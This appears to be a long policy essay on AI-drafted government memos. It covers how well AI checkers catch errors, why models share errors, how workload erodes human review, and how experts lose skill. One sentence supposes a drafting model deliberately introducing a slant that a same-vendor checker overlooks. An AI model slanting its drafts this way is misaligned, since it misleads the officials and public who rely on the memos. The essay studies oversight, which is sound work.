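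It is harder to check whether a real source supports the sentence that cites it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) gave models legal texts in which some citations were wrong. The models caught nearly all the easy errors but did worse when a citation pointed to the wrong passage of the right case. On the hardest examples, they caught 36.5 to 60.6 percent of the errors in court opinions and 51.5 to 82.7 percent in briefs. They often accepted a passage because it was on the same topic. More reasoning helped. At high effort, GPT-5.4 caught 82 percent of the errors in the hard examples from briefs, up from 64 percent. The HHS grant notices contained this kind of error, citing a study of adults to support a claim about adolescents.

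Older models did badly at finding contradictions within a document. In autumn 2024, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues planted 39 errors, such as wrong dates and swapped rows, in a table of data from policy documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found two (*Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*, 2025). Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 machine-learning papers, with each error contradicting something else in the same paper (*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, 2026). Two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, caught 12.1 percent of the errors, and 22.2 percent when told to cross-check numbers and figures. With the ordinary prompt, neither model noticed any case where the text reversed the direction of a result.

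Those models are far behind the current best, so their scores are a poor guide to what an agency could buy today. But *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found similar problems in somewhat newer models. These models rated the reliability of cancer papers much as experts did, but of 13 contradictions that people had found, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each found one and the other models found none. GPT-5 and Gemini also found some contradictions that the human reader had missed, which is a reason to use both human and AI reviewers.

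The most recent evidence concerns errors of judgment. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, took experiment designs from published papers and made a second version of each with one flaw, such as a comparison that gave one method an unfair advantage. The edit typically changed about 2 percent of the text. Models saw each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and had to choose the sounder version. Anthropic's Opus 5 chose correctly both times for 77.9 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 25 percent. The researchers had removed pairs that some models found easy, and they estimate that about 14 percent of the remaining pairs were faulty, so the score understates the model's general ability. But a real checker gets one document and no sound version to compare it with.

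The models tended to prefer the flawed design when it was more specific, more open about its methods or closer to standard practice. In one case, a model excused an information leak because the proposal had disclosed it. Good cost estimates also list specific assumptions, disclose limitations and follow standard methods. An AI checker may therefore favor a flawed estimate because it has the same polish that made the wrong brand recommendations seem coherent to human graders.

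AI checkers can also show something like automation bias. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models computer code with notes from an analysis program and asked them to find security flaws. Notes that falsely stated a safety check was present cut the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that falsely reported a missing check never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the check and found it. Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. Testing each note in a separate request raised one model's accuracy by 12 points, but a second model's gain was smaller and could be due to chance.

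Drafts contain many assurances, such as "these estimates are consistent with the agency's accident data". An office could pull out each one and have the checker test it against the data alone, instead of having it assess the whole memo.

### Two systems that divide the checking

A Portuguese program that reimburses people for energy-saving home improvements already divides the work this way. It received about 80,000 applications, each with an average of 11 documents and more than 80 items to verify. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-4o reads the documents, extracts details such as the invoice total, and compares them with what the applicant wrote. The system marks items that match "No Verification Needed", and a person checks those that differ.

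On 200 test samples, reviewers could skip about 76 percent of the item checks. The system's outputs were accurate 88 percent of the time, and most of its errors were minor or easy to spot. The applicants' appeal rate fell from 25.8 to 20.4 percent after the system was introduced, though other changes may have contributed.

Reviewers' productivity rose by only about 20 percent. Skipping 76 percent of the checks would have raised it far more if all checks took equally long, so either the skipped checks were the quick ones, which software tends to take over, or reviewers kept looking at them anyway.

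The same team built a tool that summarises companies' applications for export funding, a task closer to writing memos. Reviewers' summaries scored 0.77 for similarity to the AI's before they had the tool and 0.99 once they had it, on a scale where 1 means nearly identical. Marques and colleagues regard this as better alignment, but it could equally mean that reviewers kept the AI's text, a sign of rubber-stamping. It is impossible to tell which, because the later sample had only 11 applications and no planted errors.

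From October 2027, US states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more must pay part of the cost of SNAP food benefits. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, November 2026) uses a simulation to compare ways of choosing which cases to double-check before payment. A statistical model can rank cases by risk, or a language model can read each file and flag specific discrepancies for a person to check. Of the 27 jurisdictions above the threshold, flags alone brought 19 below it, risk scores alone brought 25, and the two together brought 26. Where both risk scores alone and the combination worked, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much.

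The cost advantage depends on Chohlas-Wood's assumptions that AI flags 80 percent of the errors visible in a file, that 80 percent of flags are real, and that a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag and corrects 80 percent of the real ones. Each corrected error then takes about eight minutes of review. Without a flag, a reviewer spends ten minutes on each part of a case and has a 50 percent chance of correcting any error there. If one part in ten contains an error, each correction takes an average of 200 minutes. Nobody has measured whether AI can find SNAP errors as reliably as assumed, although the combination stayed cheaper in most states when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions.

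Even a perfect reader of case files would miss income that applicants never reported, because the files contain no trace of it. For this reason, flags alone never got the error rate in Massachusetts below 6 percent. Similarly, a reader who sees only a policy memo would miss an inspection method that the memo omits.

### Why a second model is not a second opinion

An AI checker is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the model that wrote the draft. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on errors 2 to 7 percentage points more often across two question sets. More accurate models also shared more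 of their errors, even across companies.

When one model graded another, it marked wrong answers as right if it would have given them itself. It was especially lenient with weaker models from its own company. If the drafting model learned a wrong figure from its training data, a checker trained by the same vendor on much of the same data may well have learned it too. The checker could also overlook a slant that the drafting model introduced deliberately.

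Buying the checker from a competitor helps less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

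where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation. For these three the result is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Changing the type of system may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested AI judges of a different design, and language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident mistakes.

Suppose a drafter and a checker are each wrong on 8 percent of questions. If their errors were independent, the checker would miss 8 percent of the drafter's mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, both would be wrong on 4.8 percent of questions (0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92), so the checker would miss about 60 percent of the drafter's mistakes. This assumes that errors in drafting and checking overlap as much as errors in judging do, which nobody has shown, but it suggests that a 92 percent accuracy score could greatly overstate how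 many of the drafter's mistakes a checker would catch.

Weaker models share far fewer errors with the best ones. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.07 between the leading models and small open-weight ones. The small models were right about 66 percent of the time. By the same arithmetic, a small model would miss about 45 percent of the drafter's mistakes, fewer than the stronger checker would. But it would also object to about a third of the drafter's correct answers, compared with 3.5 percent for the stronger checker, and someone would have to deal with each objection.

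Human reviewers can be better than AI at judging what to question, and their mistakes can be independent of the model's. Analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, in a study led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, groups combining doctors and AI made the most accurate diagnoses because the two made different mistakes. A reviewer who reads the AI's draft first and adopts its view loses some of that advantage. Even so, a brake engineer who is wrong more often than the model may catch errors that three leading models would all miss.

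### Which checks software can take over

Software can do most of the work when something outside the draft fixes the answer and a program can reach it:

| Error | Work for software | Work for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Look up every reference | Settle the ones it cannot find |
| Wrong figure | Match it to the source and redo the arithmetic | Decide whether it measures the right thing |
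| Misread law | Find misquotations and wrong citations | Decide whether the passage supports the point |
| Faulty inference | Flag doubtful steps | Judge the method |
| Missing consideration | Suggest candidates from a separate search | Know which ones matter |
| Slanted selection | Find studies the draft left out | Judge whether the selection is fair |

Agencies can already hand citation and arithmetic checks to software. For arithmetic, an ordinary program that recalculates each total is safer than a language model reading the table. Software can also check whether the same accident count appears on pages 4 and 90, as the Portuguese system does with invoices. There is weaker evidence that it can detect when an assumption on page 90 contradicts a statement on page 4, so an agency should test a current model on its own documents before relying on it for that.

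The checks in the right-hand column take the most time and knowledge, so an agency that lets software do half of its checks will probably save well under half of its reviewers' hours. It also needs to keep people who can do the remaining checks, which may become harder when good AI checkers give them little practice.

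## How workload changes what reviewers catch

The checks that software can't take over all depend on the same limited hours that qualified people have for reading drafts. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to work out what happens when AI sends those people more work.

In the model, drafts arrive at random times at an office with a fixed number of review hours a week (its review capacity). A reviewer spends *r* hours on each draft and misses some errors. Some of those errors come back later as corrections or complaints, which also take up the reviewers' time.

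### The escape-rate formula

After *r* hours of review, the escape rate is

*p*(*r*) = *p*∞ + (*p*₀ − *p*∞) × *e*^(−*κr*)

Here *p*₀ is the share of drafts with an error before review, and *p*∞ is the share that would still have one however long the review lasted. Verification skill, *κ* (kappa), is how quickly a reviewer's time lowers the escape rate. At *κ* = 0.3 per hour, each 2.3 hours or so of review halves the remaining errors that review can remove, so the first hours remove the most.

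*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) traces this curve to search theory from the 1940s. The curve describes someone who searches steadily for something without knowing where it is. A reviewer who knows where drafts usually go wrong would start there and do better.

### Ten reviewers, then six

In this invented example, *p*₀ is 0.30, *p*∞ is 0.03 and *κ* is 0.3 per hour. An office has ten reviewers, each with 20 hours a week for review, and they share 20 memos. The agency then cuts the office to six reviewers and uses AI to draft 60 memos a week.

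| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total review hours a week | 200 | 120 |
| Memos a week | 20 | 60 |
| Hours per memo | 10 | 2 |
| Escape rate | 4.3% | 17.8% |
| Flawed memos a week | 0.9 | 10.7 |

The extra memos account for most of the increase in flawed memos. If the agency had cut the staff but kept to 20 memos, each memo would have had six hours of review, and about 1.5 a week would have been flawed. If it had kept all ten reviewers and tripled the memos, about 7.8 a week would have been flawed.

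More review time could not fully undo the change. Even with unlimited hours, reviewers would miss errors in 3 percent of the 60 memos, or 1.8 memos a week, twice as many as before. A better drafting model would help more. With two hours per memo, the six reviewers would return to a 4.3 percent escape rate if the share of drafts with an error fell from 30 to about 5.5 percent.

### Why drafts pile up

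The six reviewers in the example divide their hours evenly among the memos, so every memo goes out on time but gets only a brief review. If they spent ten hours on each memo, they would finish 12 of the 60 each week, and the backlog would grow by 48 a week.

Waits can be long even when an office has slightly more hours than work. If *ρ* is the share of capacity in use, *S* the average time the office takes over one draft, and *c*² a measure of how much that time varies, the average wait before anyone starts on a draft is

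*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²) / 2 × *S*

Suppose a draft takes one day to review on average and *c*² is 1. A new draft waits an average of one day if the office is 50 percent busy, four days at 80 percent, nine at 90 percent and 19 at 95 percent. When a hard draft takes three days, the drafts behind it are delayed. An office that is 50 percent busy has enough free time to catch up soon, but one that is 95 percent busy is usually still behind when the next hard draft arrives.

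AI can also make the work less predictable. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes about an hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, each task takes half an hour to review, but 15 percent come back and need more than two hours of repair on average. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes. But if manual work would take up half of the office's time, their formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without it, because long repairs delay the tasks queued behind them. If manual work would take up 90 percent of the office's time, AI shortens the wait from about five hours to three. The waits are equal at about 76 percent, and above that level AI shortens them.

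### Fewer checks and lighter ones

A reviewer with a backlog has to decide what to skip. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that the reviewer can glance at a draft and estimate the risk of an error, *π*, from signs such as vague citations or a missing calculation. An error that gets through costs *K*. An hour of the reviewer's time costs *θ*, which includes the delay to every other draft in line and so rises as the office gets busier. The cheapest policy overall is to skip every draft with a risk below *θ* / (*κK*) and to spend

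(1 / *κ*) × ln(*κKπ* / *θ*)

hours on each of the others. The table shows what this means if *κ* is 0.3 and an escaped error costs the equivalent of 100 hours (again, invented numbers).

| | Quiet week (*θ* = 1) | Busy week (*θ* = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Skip drafts with a risk below | 3.3% | 20% |
| Time on a draft with 10% risk | 3.7 hours | None |
| Time on a draft with 30% risk | 7.3 hours | 1.4 hours |
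| Risk left in that draft | 3.3% | 20% |

The reviewer in this example checks less in the busy week because each hour spent on one draft delays more of the others, not out of carelessness. But busy periods often bring harder work too, such as when several complex rules have the same deadline. In another of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, risky drafts become more common, and the resulting congestion raises the threshold for checking from about 11 to 33 percent.

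*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, found that participants adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI. Under time pressure, they prioritized finishing the task over understanding how the AI had produced its output.

Lijo works out that a reviewer who follows the rule in the last row of the table leaves the same risk in every draft they check, however risky it was at the start. If the drafting model improves, the reviewer spends less time on each draft and lets through errors at the same rate, until the drafts are good enough that the reviewer stops checking them. An agency that buys a better model might therefore get faster reviews but no fewer errors per memo.

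Reviewers can also misjudge how often the model errs. Under Lijo's assumptions, underestimating its error rate tenfold causes almost five times as much loss as overestimating it tenfold, as long as the reviewer still checks something in both cases. Reviewers who are unsure how good a new model is therefore lose less by being too suspicious than by being too trusting.

### When AI relieves an overloaded office

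An office with more work than hours can use AI to catch up only if

*r* + *p*(*r*) × *μ* < *τ*

where *μ* is the average number of hours it takes to repair an escaped error and *τ* is the number of hours the work takes by hand. The time the model needs to write a draft hardly matters.

Suppose a memo takes 20 hours to write by hand and an error that gets past review takes 120 hours to fix. With the escape rates from the ten-to-six example, a two-hour review brings the total to 2 + 0.178 × 120, or about 23 hours, which is more than writing the memo by hand. A ten-hour review brings it to 10 + 0.043 × 120, or about 15 hours. An office that cuts its reviews to two hours to clear a backlog would therefore create more work for itself later.

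The office also has to use AI for enough of its work to make up for its shortage of hours. If it has 200 hours a week and 12 memos that would take 240 hours by hand, it needs to save 40 hours. If AI saves just under five hours per memo, the office would have to use it for about 70 percent of them.

Bartolucci and Vivo point out that this calculation is only as accurate as the record of repairs. In government, the office that makes an error often isn't the one that bears the consequences. If a briefing memo overstates the benefit of brake inspections, the railways pay for it, and the office that wrote the memo may never spend any time correcting it. The office's records would then show AI reducing the workload.

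### Reading speed and errors found

Software teams have long measured how reading speed affects what reviewers find in code inspections, where colleagues read a program closely to look for faults. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) collects results from two studies that compared several speeds. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Study | Lines read per hour | Lines found to have errors | Faulty lines found per hour |
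|---|---|---|---|
| Basili and Perricone | 50 | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| | 150 | 1.2% | 1.8 |
| | 200 | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| Russell | 150 | 3.7% | 5.6 |
| | 450 | 1.5% | 6.8 |
| | 750 | 0.8% | 6.0 |

Russell's inspectors found about six faulty lines an hour at every reading speed, so those who read five times as fast found about a fifth as many per page. This matches the steep early part of the escape-rate curve, where each extra hour of review makes a large difference. Basili and Perricone's slowest readers spent three times as long on each line as the middle group but found only a third more faults, which matches the flatter part of the curve.

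The formula doesn't fit the step from 150 to 200 lines an hour. That step cuts the time per line by a quarter, which under the formula should lower the number of errors found by a quarter at most, but the number fell by half. People may start to skim above a certain speed, in which case a heavy workload does more harm than the formula predicts. The extra drop could also come from differences in the code, since inspectors probably read simple code faster and find less wrong with it. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheet errors that covers the same research, attributes the drop to speed. It also estimates that even several rounds of inspection find only about 90 percent of errors, which supports including a *p*∞ in the formula.

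*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews that caught a security flaw in Chromium OS, an open-source operating system, with 374 that missed one. Longer reviews were more likely to catch the flaw, while developers who had done more reviews were less likely to catch it. The paper recommends spreading reviews among developers to avoid fatigue. But a developer's total number of reviews is only a rough measure of how busy they were on the day of a review.

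### Monitoring while doing something else

Reviewers usually have other work to do. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulator in which they steered, managed fuel and monitored an automated system that watched for malfunctions. For one group, the automation caught a constant share of malfunctions, and for a second group, that share rose or fell every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the first group was much worse than the second at noticing malfunctions the automation missed.

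When monitoring was their only task, people caught the automation's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a later review by Parasuraman and Manzey, also found complacency when manual tasks competed with the automated one for people's attention.

Watching gauges is very different from reading a cost estimate, but the result suggests that an office should count only hours set aside for review as review capacity. A reviewer who spends two hours reading a memo while answering email may catch much less than one who spends two hours on the memo alone.

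### Patent examiners with half the time

The best evidence from government comes from the US Patent Office. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) tracked examiners across 1.4 million applications. An examiner who can't state a reason to reject an application has to grant it, much as a draft memo goes ahead unless someone objects.

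The patent office gives examiners 10 to 15 percent less time per application with each promotion. For an application in artificial intelligence, an examiner at grade GS-7 on the federal pay scale gets 45.1 hours and one at GS-14 gets 23.4. As their time fell by about half, examiners became 9 to 19 percentage points more likely to grant a patent. They searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. The checks they cut back on were therefore the ones most like looking for a faulty inference or a missing consideration in a memo.

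Frakes and Wasserman's 2017 *Comments on Examination Time Goals* reports that examiners granted fewer patents the longer they stayed at one grade, and that the rate rose again at the next promotion. This pattern counts against the possibility that examiners grant more patents for good reasons as they gain experience. The extra patents granted after promotions were also renewed and cited less often, which suggests that they were weaker. Frakes and Wasserman caution that it is hard to separate the effects of experience and promotion, especially at the lower grades. At the top promotions, examiners also lose the senior colleague who checks their decisions, so the reduced time per application may not explain the whole increase there.

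The pathologists who gave a model's estimate more weight under a ten-second countdown point the same way, though on a much shorter timescale.

### Review queues after AI adoption

Software companies adopted AI drafting early, and they log every review. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized company set engineers a goal of doubling their pull requests, which are proposed software changes that colleagues normally review before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers there until April 2026.

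| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of changes | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

This is close to what the model predicts. People reviewed a smaller share of the changes, and many of their reviews were lighter. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The table shows that the total number of changes grew 3.1-fold and the share with no written comment from a person rose from 61 to 79 percent, so the number of changes without one roughly quadrupled.

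The model also predicts that more errors will escape review, but the company's data don't show this. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Either the AI reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, or many of the old human reviews had added little. The researchers caution that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that is merely hard to maintain. An agency with the same review figures would also have less reason to feel reassured, because policy memos lack the tests that fail visibly when software breaks.

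Reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 percent of those surveyed said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. Fifty-six percent said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted writing arrived, and 22 percent said it had become easier. Forty-seven percent said they more often fell short of the thorough review they wanted to give, and 19 percent said less often.

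One interviewee could no longer rely on a colleague's track record, and said every change now needs the scrutiny an intern's work would get. The selective checking in Bartolucci and Vivo's model depends on clues like a track record. Without them, a busy reviewer still skips drafts but can't tell which are safe to skip.

### What the model leaves out

The formula does not account for reviewers tiring as they read. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56 percent said that review drained them more than it did before AI, and *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* recommends, as a general rule, stopping an inspection after two hours. If fatigue lowers *κ* as the hours add up, an overloaded office does worse than the formula predicts.

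The model also treats all reviewers as equally skilled. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) cites earlier research in which reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they found. If half of the ten reviewers in the example have a *κ* of 0.5 and the other half 0.1, the average is still 0.3, but with ten hours per memo the escape rate is 8.1 percent instead of 4.3, because the weaker reviewers miss many errors even with plenty of time. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest counting only scarce senior staff's hours as capacity, and they expect AI to shift work from junior drafting to senior checking.

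The model also treats errors that escape a long review as just as harmful as those that escape a short one, a simplification that could make light review look worse than it is. If reviewers find the most serious errors first, a two-hour check removes more harm than the escape rate suggests. The emissions experiment gives some reason to doubt that memo reviewers do this, since crowdworkers caught miscopied digits far more often than figures that measured the wrong thing.

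Finally, drafts in the model arrive at a rate that nobody controls, whereas a manager can refuse work. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that controlling that rate matters more than hiring. If the review hours needed grow by 30 percent a year, doubling the number of reviewers offsets only 2.6 years of growth. Naito writes about courts, patent offices and journals, where anyone can submit a document, and accepts that an institution that sets its own volume may be able to keep up. An agency can't limit how many public comments it receives, but it decides how many memos and rules to draft.

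### Whether AI frees time for review

AI drafting could free analysts to review memos instead of writing first drafts. With 20 memos a week, the six remaining reviewers could give each memo the same ten hours that the original ten reviewers did if each had 33 hours a week for review instead of 20. With 60 memos, each would need 100 hours a week. The time saved on drafting can therefore make up for the smaller staff only if the agency spends most of it on review and little of it on producing more documents.

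*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied software projects that adopted GitHub Copilot's AI reviewer. After adoption, people submitted about 8 percent more changes, and maintainers reviewed about 10 percent more changes, with 14 percent more comments on each.

AI drafting also has to save enough time after review. Lijo cites results from GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks. When an expert reviewed each of GPT-5's outputs and redid the failures, the work went only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast as without AI. Even if GPT-5 had made no mistakes, review time would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models should leave less to redo, but that limit rises only if review gets faster.

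AI could make review faster by raising *κ*. To reach a 4.3 percent escape rate in two hours, the six reviewers would need a *κ* of 1.5, five times the original. The Portuguese funding program's AI raised its reviewers' productivity by about 20 percent. A gain of that size in *κ* would reduce the flawed memos from 10.7 to 9.7 a week. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 68 percent of respondents said AI had made their reviewing faster, but those who used it for review had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI.

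The hours saved by AI drafting also help review only if they go to people who still work at the agency and know enough to check the drafts. If an agency dismisses its analysts because AI can write the memos, it saves on payroll, but the remaining reviewers gain no time to check them.

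## The expertise a reviewer needs and how it is kept

The knowledge a reviewer needs depends on the error. In the tank-car example, suppose a model drafts a memo recommending that railways inspect brakes monthly instead of every three months. Two people review it, each with the cited sources and a full day. One is a capable generalist who joined the safety office last year, and the other is a brake engineer with 20 years in the field. All the details are invented.

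| Error | In the memo | Generalist | Brake engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A 2019 study that does not exist | Finds it with a search | Finds it with a search |
| Wrong figure (miscopied) | 41 derailments, where the source has 14 | Finds it in the source | Thinks 41 looks high and checks |
| Wrong figure (misunderstood) | Derailments "doubled" when railways began reporting minor ones | Misses it, because the numbers match the source | Remembers the new reporting rule |
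| Misread law | A power to order inspections that applies only in emergencies | May find it by reading the statute | May miss it, though a lawyer would not |
| Faulty inference | A trial on passenger trains, used as evidence about freight | May ask whether they are comparable | Knows how the brakes differ |
| Missing consideration | Nothing about trackside sensors that detect overheated wheels | Misses it | Asks why they are missing |
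| Slanted selection | A 2009 report in favor of monthly inspections, without the agency's 2012 decision against them | Misses it | Remembers the decision |

The generalist will find two of the seven errors and has a fair chance of finding two more. A second day would help with the second pair but probably not with the other three, because nothing in the memo or its sources points to them. In the escape-rate formula, knowing the subject raises verification skill (*κ*), because the engineer knows where to look first, and lowers *p*∞, the share of drafts that stay flawed however long the review lasts.

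The engineer can't review the whole analysis alone either. A lawyer should read the legal section, and a data analyst who works with the accident database may know of faults in it the engineer has never heard of. The engineer might also skip looking up the 2019 study if its result matches what they have seen in rail yards. But software can already do most of the checks the generalist is good at, and as an office automates those, it needs proportionally more of the engineer's kind of knowledge.

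Both reviewers also need to know how models fail. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which language models' stated confidence was 80 to 100 percent whether or not their answers were right. They also cite a theoretical argument that even a well-calibrated model will invent some rare facts. A reviewer who knows this will check the date of a minor accident before the date of a famous one, and will pay little attention to how certain a paragraph sounds. That research dates from 2024 and 2025, so this knowledge needs regular updating. Reviewers still need to know the subject, since wrong advice misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI.

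### Bainbridge's argument

The engineer learned about the reporting rule by working with accident reports for years, and about the 2012 decision by helping to write it. An engineer who joins after a model has taken over the drafting may never do either kind of work.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, trace this worry to *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about automated industrial plants. She argued that designers automate the tasks they can and leave a human operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. But operators maintain their skill by doing the routine work that the machine now does, and taking over in unusual conditions requires more skill than that work did. The first operators of an automated plant can cope because they learned to run it by hand, but their successors will not have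 that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

Today's reviewers of AI drafts are like those first operators. Research on airline pilots suggests that the judgment reviewers need is more fragile than manual skill. According to Margondai and colleagues, pilots who rely on automation largely keep their ability to handle the controls but get worse at diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

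Earlier tools give some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues also cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They hypothesize that generative AI might be different because it composes the argument as well as doing the calculations.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known field evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Because the centres used it only on some days, the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without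 it in the three months after.

Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

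This was an observational study, so other changes at the centres could explain the drop. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points to workload. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Patients in the later period were also slightly younger and more often male, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

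Doctors using AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, also below the original 28.4 percent, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. This makes the result harder to interpret, because the doctors may have been looking less carefully even with the AI on, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

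The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20 percent, while the study's main measure fell by 21 percent. Critics also note that the first drop was not statistically significant, but the similar size of the two drops weakens this objection. The number of advanced adenomas stayed level, which is harder to reconcile with a loss of skill, but they are so rare that the study could have missed a drop of almost half.

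Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months and suggests that the doctors' habits changed instead. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, similarly suggest that doctors may have shifted their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the examination, which they call "skill reallocation". In a reply printed with the letter, the original researchers describe their work as "hypothesis-generating".

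A newer trial in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
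|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A habit of waiting for the AI's marker could fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a drop of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, so ordinary improvement may have hidden a loss.

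A third study followed 53 doctors for three years. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that, in examinations without AI, doctors with high detection rates kept improving and those with low rates showed no significant change.

So it is uncertain whether AI made these doctors worse. An analyst who stops drafting loses more practice than the doctors did, because a doctor using AI still steers the camera and looks at the whole bowel, while an analyst who receives a finished memo may never open the accident reports.

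### Professionals and beginners who learn with AI

An experiment with patent lawyers comes closer to policy work. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers randomly gave an AI drafting assistant to some of 133 lawyers at 11 firms. After three months, all the lawyers marked up a draft without AI, a task much like review. Senior lawyers who had used AI did better than those who had not. Juniors showed no average gain, although AI had improved their drafts more than seniors' while they were using it.

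Neither group got worse on average, which is evidence against rapid skill loss. The results also suggest that people learn from AI drafts if they already know enough to judge them. A supervisor could easily misread the juniors' progress, because their work with AI had improved the most.

Riva and colleagues cite evidence of more lasting gains among customer-support staff, who kept part of their improvement when their AI assistant went down. The assistant drew on the best performers' conversations, so it may have taught the others good answers. To have the same effect, a model that drafts memos would have to pass on similar knowledge, such as why the engineer distrusts a figure.

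Results for people learning something new vary with how they use AI:

- In one experiment, 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI averaged about 50 percent on a later quiz, and those without it 67 percent.
- In another, 211 people learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on tests without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the gains went mainly to people who asked the AI to explain concepts. People who had it write text lost their gains once it was gone.
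- Nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48 percent better in practice and 17 percent worse in the exam. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm.

The developers and essay writers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener learners. The mathematics experiment is stronger evidence that design matters, because the researchers decided which version students got.

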